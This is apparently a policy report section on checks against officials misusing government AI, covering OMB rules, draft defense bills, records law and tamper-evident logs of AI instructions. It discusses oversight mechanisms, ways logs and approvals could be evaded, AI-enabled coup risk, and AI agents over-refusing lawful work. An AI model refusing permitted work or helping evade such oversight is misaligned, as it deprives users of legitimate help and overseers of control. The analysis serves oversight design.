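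The rules on how the government chooses its vendors have a similar gap. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. GSA can test a vendor's model for political bias, but an official who told an evaluation tool to mark down a company that had refused an order would break no purchasing rule written specifically for AI.

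### National security agencies

M-25-21 and M-26-04 both exempt national security systems, which broadly means systems for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. M-25-21 also exempts the intelligence agencies from its minimum practices and from publishing inventories of their AI uses, and the Department of Defense doesn't have to list its individual uses. The need for secrecy justifies some of these exemptions, because a public entry for an AI tool that tracks foreign submarines, for example, would help the foreign navy.

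But some of the exempt offices work inside the country. The Department of Homeland Security and the Treasury each have an intelligence office that legally belongs to the intelligence community. If an official had one of those offices merge the records on the protest organizers, OMB's minimum practices for AI would not apply, even though the same people would be on the list. Privacy law and the rules on domestic intelligence would still apply.

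For national security systems, M-25-21 refers agencies to other executive policies, such as the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and its directive on autonomous weapons. The president can change these policies as easily as OMB can change its memoranda. In June 2026, for example, Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive.

The Pentagon has adopted the purchasing rules on bias. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent the military services templates for applying M-26-04. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, and standard language for bid requests and contracts. Tenaglia wrote that following the White House directives was mandatory, but that each part of the department could adapt the templates' wording. None of the terms Harper describes requires human oversight of a model or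 limits what the department may use it for. An officer buying a language model therefore has detailed instructions for checking the model's political neutrality, but these templates include none for checking the neutrality of the people who use it.

### What a revocable rule is worth

The executive can waive all these limits, interpret them narrowly or withdraw them, and it has already done some of this. OMB rescinded the Biden administration's roughly year-old memorandum on the same subject with one sentence in M-25-21. OPM narrowed the high-impact category for hiring without amending M-25-21. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. If the clause became a formal rule, GSA would normally have to seek public comment again before removing it.

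OMB memoranda are a way of managing the executive branch, so a new president should be able to change them. Some revisions also correct mistakes. Tillipman said the changes to GSA's clause reflected how unworkable the requirement for "unbiased" models was, both technically and in contracts.

Even revocable rules can create duties that outlast them. If M-26-04 lapses in December 2027, contracts that agencies signed under it will still contain its terms, and the agencies will have to renegotiate those contracts or wait for them to end. Some of M-25-21's requirements would also survive without it. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to inventory their AI uses, so OMB can change the format of the inventories but can't abolish them.

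The rules also produce evidence. Because agencies had published their inventories, FedScoop could report that several had reasoned much as OPM did, concluding that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision. A waiver requires a written justification, and the Chief AI Officer has to recertify it every year. An investigator can compare that justification with what the agency did to see whether the stated reason was false. Officials may also hesitate to put a false reason in writing, even if they would readily give a spoken order.

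Reversing a rule, or proposing a bad one, can also provoke opposition. GSA first released its clause as part of a contract update, with only a few weeks for comment, and the backlash led it to drop the license for any lawful purpose. It received more than 75 comments on the June draft and changed the text again. But most of the pressure came from companies with a commercial interest, which may not object to a change that harms only the public.

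How well M-25-21 prevents a single official from directing government AI depends on who the official is. It is a moderately strong safeguard against a mid-level official, who would have to mislead a reviewer and a Chief AI Officer and would leave a paper trail. An agency head can choose a compliant Chief AI Officer but would still have to worry about the public summaries. The safeguard is weak against the White House, because the body that receives the waivers reports to the person who wants them. In national security systems, where the consequences could be worst, most of the evidence is never created.

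OMB could improve the rules without waiting for Congress. It could require agencies to record any instruction that changes a high-impact system's purpose, and have someone outside the agency approve each waiver. It could also send every waiver to the inspector general and the relevant congressional committees on the day it takes effect. A later OMB director could cancel these changes, but Congress would keep the waivers it had already received.

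## Limits that Congress writes into law

A president can withdraw an OMB memorandum without anyone's approval, but repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress, so statutes are the more durable limit on government AI. Presidents do sometimes argue that a particular statute intrudes on their powers. Many of the current proposals are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, because it is one of the few bills that Congress reliably passes. The drafts for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026, focus on ensuring that a person decides when to use force, but do little to ensure that more than one person takes part in that decision.

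### Five kinds of limit

Congress can ban a use of AI, require a human decision, require a design feature, attach a condition to money or demand a report. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the full Senate in June, has examples of all five. An agency may not spend public money on something the law forbids, so each kind of limit also affects what the Pentagon can buy.

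| Kind of limit | Example from the bill | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | AI may not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | The Pentagon can't buy a system for that purpose |
| Required human decision | People must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons | The vendor has to design the weapon so that they can |
| Required design feature | Operators must have a way to shut down a system that behaves illegally | The vendor has to build it in, or the weapon should fail its review |
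| Condition on money | The Pentagon may not spend anything on lowering the alert level of its intercontinental missiles | Officials can't sign a contract for the forbidden work |
| Reporting duty | The Pentagon must report every year until 2037 on how it applies the rules for AI weapons | The purchase goes ahead, and Congress hears about it later |

A ban on a named product is the easiest to enforce, because a contracting officer only has to check the name. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 already bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the new bill would add ten more Chinese developers. A ban on a use is harder to enforce. An office can lawfully buy a general-purpose assistant to summarize contracts and later tell it to profile protesters, and nobody reviews that instruction.

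Congress can partly solve this by requiring a feature as a condition of sale. Under the Senate bill, the Pentagon couldn't sign, renew or extend a contract for AI unless the contractor supplied a detailed inventory of the system. The inventory would include an audit trail of who changed each component, when and why, and the contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours. Investigators would want that audit trail after an incident like the overnight change to Grok's system prompt. But the contractor would send the inventory to the Pentagon's own AI office, which may not want to investigate a change that the defense secretary ordered.

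### The rules already in force

Until Congress passes something stronger, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change alone. Three officials must approve a new type of weapon before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), which lets one person decide instead of three.

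The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, this doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. An officer can assess the situation, decide to launch the weapon and leave it to choose its targets.

Congress has mostly responded to the directive by asking for information. Since the fiscal 2024 law, the Pentagon has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 law added annual reports on approvals, and the 2026 law added a written notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the waiver's expected length. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. The notice also gives Congress no power to block a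 waiver.

Another provision of the 2026 law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so the deadline might not apply to a powerful model reserved for ten senior officials. This gap is a concern because exclusive access is one of Forethought's three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. The law also created a steering committee to write policy for more advanced AI, including guardrails against misuse. One of its two chairs is the deputy secretary, who can also waive the directive. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, but by the end of June 2026 the Pentagon had released nothing to show that the committee existed.

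President Trump's June order to rewrite the directive also calls for yearly reviews, partly to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command." The phrase leaves open whether the commander or the law takes priority when they conflict. Forethought thinks singular loyalty could arise from this ambiguity.

### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate bill would put much of the directive's subject matter into permanent law. It sets out several features that autonomous weapons and AI for lethal targeting should have:

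- operators can supervise the system during a mission;
- commanders can stop its use of force at any stage;
- operators can take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- operators get enough information to understand what it is doing;
- it keeps records of its target data, its reasoning and the operator's actions, so that reviewers can check an attack afterwards.

All five duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable." The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design," which lets a manufacturer argue that its weapon's design made recall impossible. The duty to keep records doesn't have the second loophole, so it may be the strongest of the five.

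The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work under realistic conditions. Arms Control Today notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office might then lack the staff to do the checks, even if the law requires them.

A new repository would collect reports of malfunctions, near misses and unintended behavior, on the model of aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system picked a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. These reports should help engineers find faults, but they would be less useful against a commander who gives an improper order within the rules of engagement, because the weapon would have done what the commander intended. The bill also protects operators who report that a weapon is unreliable or has a confusing interface,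 but those grounds don't include questions about a mission's purpose, such as Colonel Kim's question in Seoul about what the helicopters were for.

Another section, on tampering by vendors, would require some contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about an acute national security risk, including one caused by someone altering a model's training data or system prompt without authorization. It covers contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. After receiving a report, the defense secretary would have seven days to notify the armed services committees. This improves on the GSA clause, which sends notices about weakened guardrails only to the executive. But if the secretary had asked for the alteration, the vendor could reasonably treat it as authorized and report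 nothing.

Another section requires the Pentagon to issue regulations that keep the use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. Reviewers must be able to find out who was responsible for each use of force, and exercises must test whether operators would question the system or go along with it. But the section also requires weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive," so the Pentagon could change part of what the statute requires by rewriting its own directive.

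The whole framework for autonomous weapons has exceptions too. The review and design rules exempt mines and some defenses against incoming attacks, among other things. Under the bill, nothing in the framework prevents the military from rapidly deploying AI in a war or a national security crisis. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a navy under missile attack can't wait for a full test report. But an official who wants to misuse the system may also be the one who says there is a crisis.

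### One reviewer instead of three

Arms Control Today describes the U.S. Senate bill as codifying the directive's existing review, but the bill is weaker in one important respect. The directive requires approval from three officials, while the bill requires it from only one, whom the defense secretary can choose. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, or anyone else the secretary designates, conducts the review "in consultation with" the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The vice chairman could object, but the bill doesn't require the vice chairman's approval.

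The Pentagon could keep all three approvers, because the bill sets only a minimum. But the bill refers to the directive's process as a "predecessor," which suggests that the new review would replace the old one. A later secretary could then drop two of the three approvals without breaking the law. Each approval would also last three years and cover "substantially similar" weapons, so a single reviewer could approve a whole group of them.

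The committee may have wanted faster reviews rather than fewer checks. One accountable reviewer can sometimes do a better job than three who each assume the others have read the file. But a secretary who wants a dangerous weapon would then need only one signature. Congress could at least restore a second approver by changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of."

### Which bills would limit surveillance at home

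The Senate bill bars the Pentagon from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It also bars using AI to monitor, profile or target people in the United States, or to analyze information about them, in ways the Constitution doesn't permit. That last ban applies wherever the data came from, presumably including data brokers.

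This ban would add little to existing law. It forbids only what the Constitution already forbids, and it exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law." If a Pentagon official wanted to use purchased location data to list protest organizers, the argument would still be about whether existing law allowed that.

The ban may not apply to that official. A later part of the same section exempts all systems except lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. An AI model that compiles lists of protesters would therefore be exempt unless someone used the lists to choose targets for attack. A court might decide that Congress intended the ban to cover more surveillance than that, but the committee should make this explicit in the text. And because the bill applies to the Pentagon, it wouldn't stop a civilian agency from merging tax and immigration records.

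Arms Control Today lists separate bills from several Democrats, including Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, and one from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee took most of its language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added large parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. Arms Control Today says the committee's text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

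Gillibrand's bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, whereas the committee bans it only from the decision to launch. Under the committee's ban, a president choosing among strike options could be relying on targets that an AI system selected. Neither ban would require anyone besides the president to agree to the launch.

The committee's text probably has the best chance of becoming law, since the committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base bill. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps members of Congress are taking but say important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

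### The House version and the unfinished bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee's text gives the Pentagon more freedom. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify who authorized, supervised and ended each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues find that the Senate text is much more detailed and sets a clearer minimum standard.

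Identifying the responsible person is useful in both versions. It makes it harder for a commander to blame the machine, and people may behave better if they know investigators can trace an order to them. But it doesn't prevent an order from someone who expects to stay in power or be pardoned.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, while the Senate version had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Senators had withdrawn a motion to take up their bill on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong AI rules in the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). On 3 December lawmakers were still considering chip export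 controls for the bill, The Washington Sun reported. None of the AI provisions in either version was law yet, and negotiators could still drop or weaken any of them.

### Conditions on money

The NDAA sets policy, but a separate appropriations act supplies most of the money. The Senate's November 2026 draft for fiscal 2027 would provide about $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Because the act funds so much of the department, a single sentence in it can affect the whole department. For example, Congress could bar the Pentagon from using any of the money to operate an AI system that combines several agencies' records about people in the United States. Such conditions usually expire with the budget year, so Congress would have to renew them.

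Congress can also withhold a smaller amount to put pressure on an official. The U.S. Senate bill would freeze 15% of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's office until the secretary delivers an overdue missile strategy. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version has many such restrictions, and sees both versions of the bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Freezing travel money may be a good way to get a late report, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is using AI to stay in power.

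Cheap AI weakens the power of the purse in another way. A surveillance program that needs 500 analysts also needs salaries, offices and probably a line in the budget, all of which auditors can find. If an agency already has a general-purpose AI agent, an official can give it an illegal task for a few dollars. The spending condition still applies, but there is no new contract for anyone to notice. Congress would do better to fund only systems with a particular safeguard, because the safeguard then applies to every instruction, however little it costs.

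### Buying AI that follows the law

One such safeguard could be a model that refuses to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their users only within the law. Developers would train them to refuse actions that violate at least the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The article argues that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers no longer need to translate a few statutes into computer code, as older proposals would have done.

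The Senate bill says that weapons should operate in line with American and international law, but it doesn't tell developers to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. Congress could address this gap through procurement, by barring agencies from buying an AI agent for high-stakes actions until independent testers have checked how it responds to illegal instructions.

The testers could give the agent pairs of similar requests. It should refuse to open tax investigations into people because they organized a protest, but agree to investigate everyone whose return has the same suspicious deduction. The pairs would show whether the agent can tell the difference or refuses anything that mentions an investigation. The testers should keep the exact requests secret, so that a vendor can't train its model to pass only those.

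The hardest question is whose reading of the law the agent should apply. The agency's lawyers may approve whatever their boss wants, and the developer is a private company. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts disagree with each other, and thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake.

A government AI agent should refuse what a statute or a settled court ruling plainly forbids, and send unclear cases to a lawyer outside the requesting official's office. Congress and the courts should define settled law, so that neither the agency nor the vendor can redefine it.

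Critics worry that such agents would refuse too much. If an agency's agents receive 50,000 lawful instructions a day and wrongly refuse 1% of them, staff will face 500 mistaken refusals a day and will soon ask for a less cautious model. In a war, a mistaken refusal could cost lives. An appeal process would help, but the safeguard won't constrain an official who can override every refusal alone. Overrides should require two people, at least one of whom doesn't answer to the official who gave the instruction.

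The other fear is that a developer could use legal compliance as an excuse to veto policies it dislikes. This was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The concern is fair because whoever trains the model influences which requests it refuses. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the list of required refusals itself and having outsiders test for both excessive and missed refusals. The developer would still have some influence over borderline cases.

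Even a well-trained AI agent may not recognize abuse when an official splits it into steps that each look legal. It might more easily recognize a single, flagrantly illegal order. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu, the South Korean army lawyer, recognized illegal orders months before the Constitutional Court ruled. An agent could in principle do so as quickly, but only if its developers had trained it to question a head of state's claim to emergency powers.

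### Requiring a human and requiring several

A rule that a human must decide protects people against a machine's mistakes, and sometimes against a commander's haste, but the person who decides may be the one who intends the harm. President Yoon would have satisfied such a rule, as would a commander who alone orders an autonomous strike, watches it on a screen and signs the record afterwards.

Neither the Senate committee's text nor the House provisions on command responsibility would require a second person to approve an individual high-stakes action. The bans can stop a single official from using AI in certain ways, if someone enforces them. The design rules give operators a chance to intervene, which could matter if an operator disagrees with the commander. But the bill doesn't require an independent operator, and as automation improves, one person may be both commander and operator.

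The Senate bill already contains a suitable place for a stronger rule. It orders the Pentagon to issue binding security standards for AI agents by 15 December 2027, covering what agents may do, which data they may use and when someone may change their permissions. Congress could add a clause such as this:

*No AI agent may carry out a high-stakes action unless the system has verified separate approvals from at least two authorized people, one of whom the requesting official cannot appoint, direct or dismiss.*

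The clause would need to define high-stakes actions and set a narrow procedure for emergencies. It should also forbid the Pentagon from buying or running an agent that can't enforce the rule, so that vendors have to build in enforcement before they deliver the software. Civilian agencies would need a similar law.

A statute this specific could become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could set them to expire after one or two years so that it has to revisit them. That makes sense for testing methods and technical standards. The requirement for a second approver should have no expiry date, because an official who wants to act alone could otherwise wait for it to lapse.

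## What federal records law requires agencies to keep

Congress hasn't yet required a second approver for high-stakes uses of AI, so the main check on an official may be the chance that somebody later reads what the official told the AI to do. That requires a surviving copy. The Federal Records Act of 1950 determines what agencies must keep, and the Presidential Records Act does the same for the White House. But an agency has some room to treat an instruction to an AI agent as disposable, and in 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional.

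### What counts as a record

A federal record is recorded information, in any format, that meets two tests. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to preserve it, as evidence of the government's organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures, operations or other activities, or because the information is valuable. The second test excludes messages such as an email about lunch. An email ordering a tax audit is a record even if the sender deletes it, because the statute covers information "appropriate for preservation" as well as information an agency has actually preserved.

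Agencies must also create records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions. Their records policies must "make possible a proper scrutiny by the Congress," protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions, and cover substantive decisions that officials reach orally. If an official orders an audit over the phone, for example, someone should record the order. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum to federal agencies dated 21 August 2026, applies all of these requirements to AI.

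### The August 2026 guidance

Under the memorandum, using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems or controlled it, and whether they have some other business or legal need to keep it. It doesn't rank these factors and leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

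| AI material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Query results that the agency never acts on | Not a record |
| A prompt that staff save in an agency system and circulate or use for official purposes | Record |
| AI meeting notes that one employee keeps as a reminder | Not a record |
| AI meeting notes that staff circulate | Record |
| A log of all employees' AI use that the agency has never used | Not a record |
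| Part of that log, once the agency uses it in an investigation | Record |
| Commercial software such as ChatGPT | Not a record |
| Models or code that the agency writes | Record |

In one of the memorandum's examples, an employee asks an AI platform questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, even if she turned on the platform's audit trail, which logs her queries and results. This makes sense because agencies don't have to keep rough notes that nobody else sees or relies on.

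The rule for an agency-wide audit trail is harder to defend. An agency may log everything its employees do with AI, but the log doesn't become a record until the agency puts it to official use, for example to investigate an employee. The Federal Records Act therefore protects the log only after somebody suspects wrongdoing. If nobody has noticed that an official told an AI agent to list protest organizers, the agency can delete the log without the National Archives' approval. If the head of the agency gave the instruction, the staff who would have to start an investigation work for the person they would investigate.

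An agency can destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but some schedules let it do so quickly. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need to meet any legal or financial obligation. The agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. An intermediary record is one that staff use to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it as soon as the later record exists. For most other AI material, the schedule depends on what the AI produced, so an email that AI wrote is kept as long as any similar email. Reviewers often found the FBI's improper searches weeks or months afterward, and by then an agency might already have destroyed a transitory record.

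### An instruction that an agent carries out

The memorandum lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents. All five produce text for a person to read, and none involves an agent that acts on an instruction. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

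In the case of the protest organizers, the enforcement files that the agent opens are clearly records, but it is less certain whether the official's instruction is one.

The argument that the instruction is a record rests mainly on the statute. An official gave it in the course of public business, and it is the best evidence of what the agency decided. It also satisfies several of the National Archives' factors, because the agency used it in official business and it was the decision itself rather than just material the official relied on in deciding. If the official had emailed the same words to an analyst, hardly anyone would doubt that the email was a record. The duty to document decisions also supports this, because without the instruction nothing may show why the agency opened the files.

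An agency lawyer who wanted to destroy the instruction could still find support in the memorandum. Its examples indicate that a prompt is likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and either circulate it to other employees or use it for official purposes. The lawyer could argue that nobody saved this prompt and that the official didn't circulate it, because an AI agent isn't an employee. The audit trail may contain a copy, but an unused audit trail isn't a record. If that argument failed, the lawyer could call the instruction an intermediary record and destroy it once the enforcement files existed, or call it transitory because the agent needed it for only a few minutes.

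The lawyer has the weaker case. An agency can't exempt information from the act by failing to save it, because the act also covers what the agency should have preserved, as the memorandum acknowledges when it discusses the definition. The instruction is also more than a step toward creating the files, because it may be the only evidence of why the official chose those people. But the agency decides first whether to keep the instruction, probably in private, and the instruction may be gone before anyone can dispute that decision. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their AI interactions. This is especially true when agents do the work, because no analyst is left who remembers the order.

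A system prompt may have slightly better protection. The National Archives treats agency-written AI code as a likely record, along with commercial software that an agency has modified so much that its code is unique. But an agency could argue that its system prompt is ordinary text in an unmodified product. The National Archives could settle both questions by stating that any instruction an agent acts on, including a standing one, is a record from the moment an official enters it.

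### Copies that only the vendor holds

When an agency uses a model on a vendor's servers, the only log may also be on those servers. According to the National Archives, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" AI-created information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. That changes if staff download the information or otherwise capture it in an agency system and use it for official purposes. This reasoning may suit an answer that nobody used, but it doesn't fit an official's instruction to the model, because the official made the instruction and the statute covers what agencies make as well as what they receive.

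The vendor may not have a copy either. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the vendor agrees not to store the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Agencies have good reason to want such terms, because foreign spies may attack a vendor's servers and the prompts may contain taxpayers' private details. But if an agency with such a contract saves nothing itself, no copy of the instruction will exist.

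Agencies can avoid this without giving vendors more data. An agency's own computers could save each instruction before sending it to the vendor, and block the agent from running if they can't save a copy.

### Messages on Signal

Officials can also avoid government systems. In March 2025 senior officials coordinated military strikes in Yemen through a group chat on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued five agency heads in the chat. One of them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, was also the acting Archivist of the United States, which made him responsible for responding when other agency heads unlawfully destroyed records.

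In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that all five agencies had rules on copying messages about official business from private apps into government systems, generally within 20 days. He thought those rules were probably adequate, but by the time of the first hearing, the Treasury had managed to save only part of the chat.

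Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, writes that another lawsuit revealed 13 more Signal groups that high-ranking officials used even after President Trump told his cabinet to stop using the app. One group included Rubio, Defense Secretary Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It deleted its messages every eight hours while Rubio was still acting Archivist.

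An official could stay out of even a complete AI log by sending an order over Signal to an aide, who would then type it into the agent. The log would show only the aide's name, and the message showing who gave the order might be deleted the same day. Records rules for AI therefore need to cover the order behind an instruction, for example by requiring the aide to enter the name of whoever requested it.

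### Who can sue over destroyed records

Outside groups can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency actions, but a 1991 appeals court ruling, *Armstrong v. Bush*, limits what they can challenge. They can argue that an agency's records policy is inadequate, or that the agency head or the Archivist has refused to start the enforcement process. They can't ask a court to review an employee's destruction of records in violation of the agency's policy, so if one official deletes an instruction, they can't challenge that deletion under the Federal Records Act.

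In June 2025 Boasberg granted part of American Oversight's motion, ordering the agency heads to notify Rubio of any Signal chats they knew of that contained records at risk of deletion. Rubio then had to ask the attorney general to act and tell Congress that he had asked. The attorney general could refuse. Boasberg did not order the officials to preserve their messages, because the act doesn't provide that remedy, and he could do nothing about messages that were already gone. In September the two sides asked to pause the case while they tried to resolve it. As of July 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* listed no docket activity since early December 2025.

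Watchdog groups have a better chance in court against an agency-wide practice. In an earlier case, Boasberg let a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency proceed because the plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that staff had been told verbally not to write down substantive matters. In 2024 another judge ordered a referral to the attorney general over a health agency's practice of deleting lower-level employees' email accounts 30 days after they left. If an agency told all its staff they needn't keep instructions to AI agents, a group could similarly argue that this policy permits the destruction of records.

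A court can also order an agency to preserve documents that someone has sued for under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records. A court did this in March 2025 in a case about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). But the protest organizers would have to suspect that the instruction existed and request it before the agency deleted it. They might also seek it through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, but that also requires a surviving copy.

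### The White House

The president and the president's senior advisers fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978 rather than the Federal Records Act. Congress passed the 1978 law after the Watergate scandal. It requires the White House to preserve official records, which become available to the public after the president leaves office.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the act "invalid in its entirety," according to a complaint by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026). The White House then narrowed its record-keeping rules. Another complaint, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*, alleges that the new rules exempted messages on unofficial accounts and let the president keep records for personal use. Shaub's *A New Low?* (2026) calls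 the Justice Department's position an extraordinary constitutional claim that threatens decades of practice.

Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the Presidential Records Act is probably constitutional. He relied partly on the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property, and on "almost 50 years of practice," as 6abc's *Judge orders Trump administration to comply with Presidential Records Act* reports. His injunction took effect on 26 May. It covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). Bates did not extend it to the president or vice president.

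The government appealed. At a hearing on 16 October, appeals judges pressed its lawyer to identify a limit on the president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. They had apparently not ruled by early December, and the case could reach the Supreme Court (Johnson, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). For now the act remains law, and a court order requires White House staff to follow it, but no court order requires the president to do so.

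Even a government defeat might not change that. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2022 describes an earlier suit over meetings, including with Vladimir Putin, at which Trump refused to have a recordkeeper present. The court concluded it had no authority to oversee a president's day-to-day compliance.

Dille (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two leading House Democrats have pressed for records of the president's AI use. If a president typed an order into an agency's AI system, the agency would have received it in the course of public business, so the agency's copy should be a federal record. But if the White House ran the system, the president's staff might hold the only copy.

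### Making AI logs federal records

Congress could require every agency to log all instructions to government AI and the actions that follow, and designate those logs as federal records from the moment they exist. Forethought has proposed giving AI logs this status. An agency could then delete them only under an approved schedule, and an agency head who learned of a threatened unlawful deletion would have to notify the Archivist. The law should also set a minimum retention period, so that an agency can't classify the logs as transitory. Detecting altered logs is a separate technical problem.

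The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs of AI agents' actions, and a federal cybersecurity agency would help ensure that civilian agencies apply them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). But under the National Archives' guidance, a log an agency keeps for security isn't a record until somebody uses it. Congress would still need to add a sentence making the logs records, and extend the requirement to the military.

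One objection to comprehensive logs is their volume. More than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI in May 2026, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). If each typed 20 instructions on each of 250 working days, the government would produce 17 billion a year. At two kilobytes each, they would take up 34 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Recording every step an agent takes would need much more space, perhaps 17 petabytes at one megabyte per instruction, but a national government could still afford it. Searching the logs and checking the results for secrets and private details before releasing them would probably cost more than storage.

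Privacy is a more serious problem. The logs would contain taxpayers' details that officials had pasted into prompts, and probably some employees' questions about their own health. An agency head could search the logs for staff who had asked how to contact an inspector general. To reduce these risks, the logs could refer to case files instead of copying them, and searching for a named employee could require approval from someone outside the agency.

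Comprehensive logs could also discourage officials from thinking freely. A government lawyer might not dare ask an AI model for the best argument for a plan she intends to oppose if she expected her question to appear in a newspaper. Some officials might switch to private devices, where the agency would have no log.

Congress could protect most of this deliberation by setting different rules for an AI system's advice and its actions. If the system only answers a question, the agency could follow the existing rules, under which many such exchanges are not records. If the system opens a database, sends a message or changes a file, the log of that action should count as a record, and the agency should keep it for at least five years, which is longer than a presidential term. For high-stakes actions, the agency should also keep the conversation that led to the instruction, because the official's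 earlier questions may be the only evidence of motive.

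## How a tamper-evident log of instructions works

A duty to keep AI logs achieves little if an administrator can edit them. Before anyone reads the log, the administrator could replace the name of the official who gave an instruction, delete the instruction or add an approval nobody gave. Such changes are still possible in a tamper-evident log, but outsiders can detect them, even without being able to read the log. The basic technique is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping documents.

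### What an entry contains

Before an agent starts on an instruction, such as the one to list the protest organizers, the log should store:

- a serial number and the time;
- the person who entered the instruction, and whoever asked for it;
- the exact text, the stated purpose and the legal basis;
- any approvals;
- hashes that identify the model and its system prompt.

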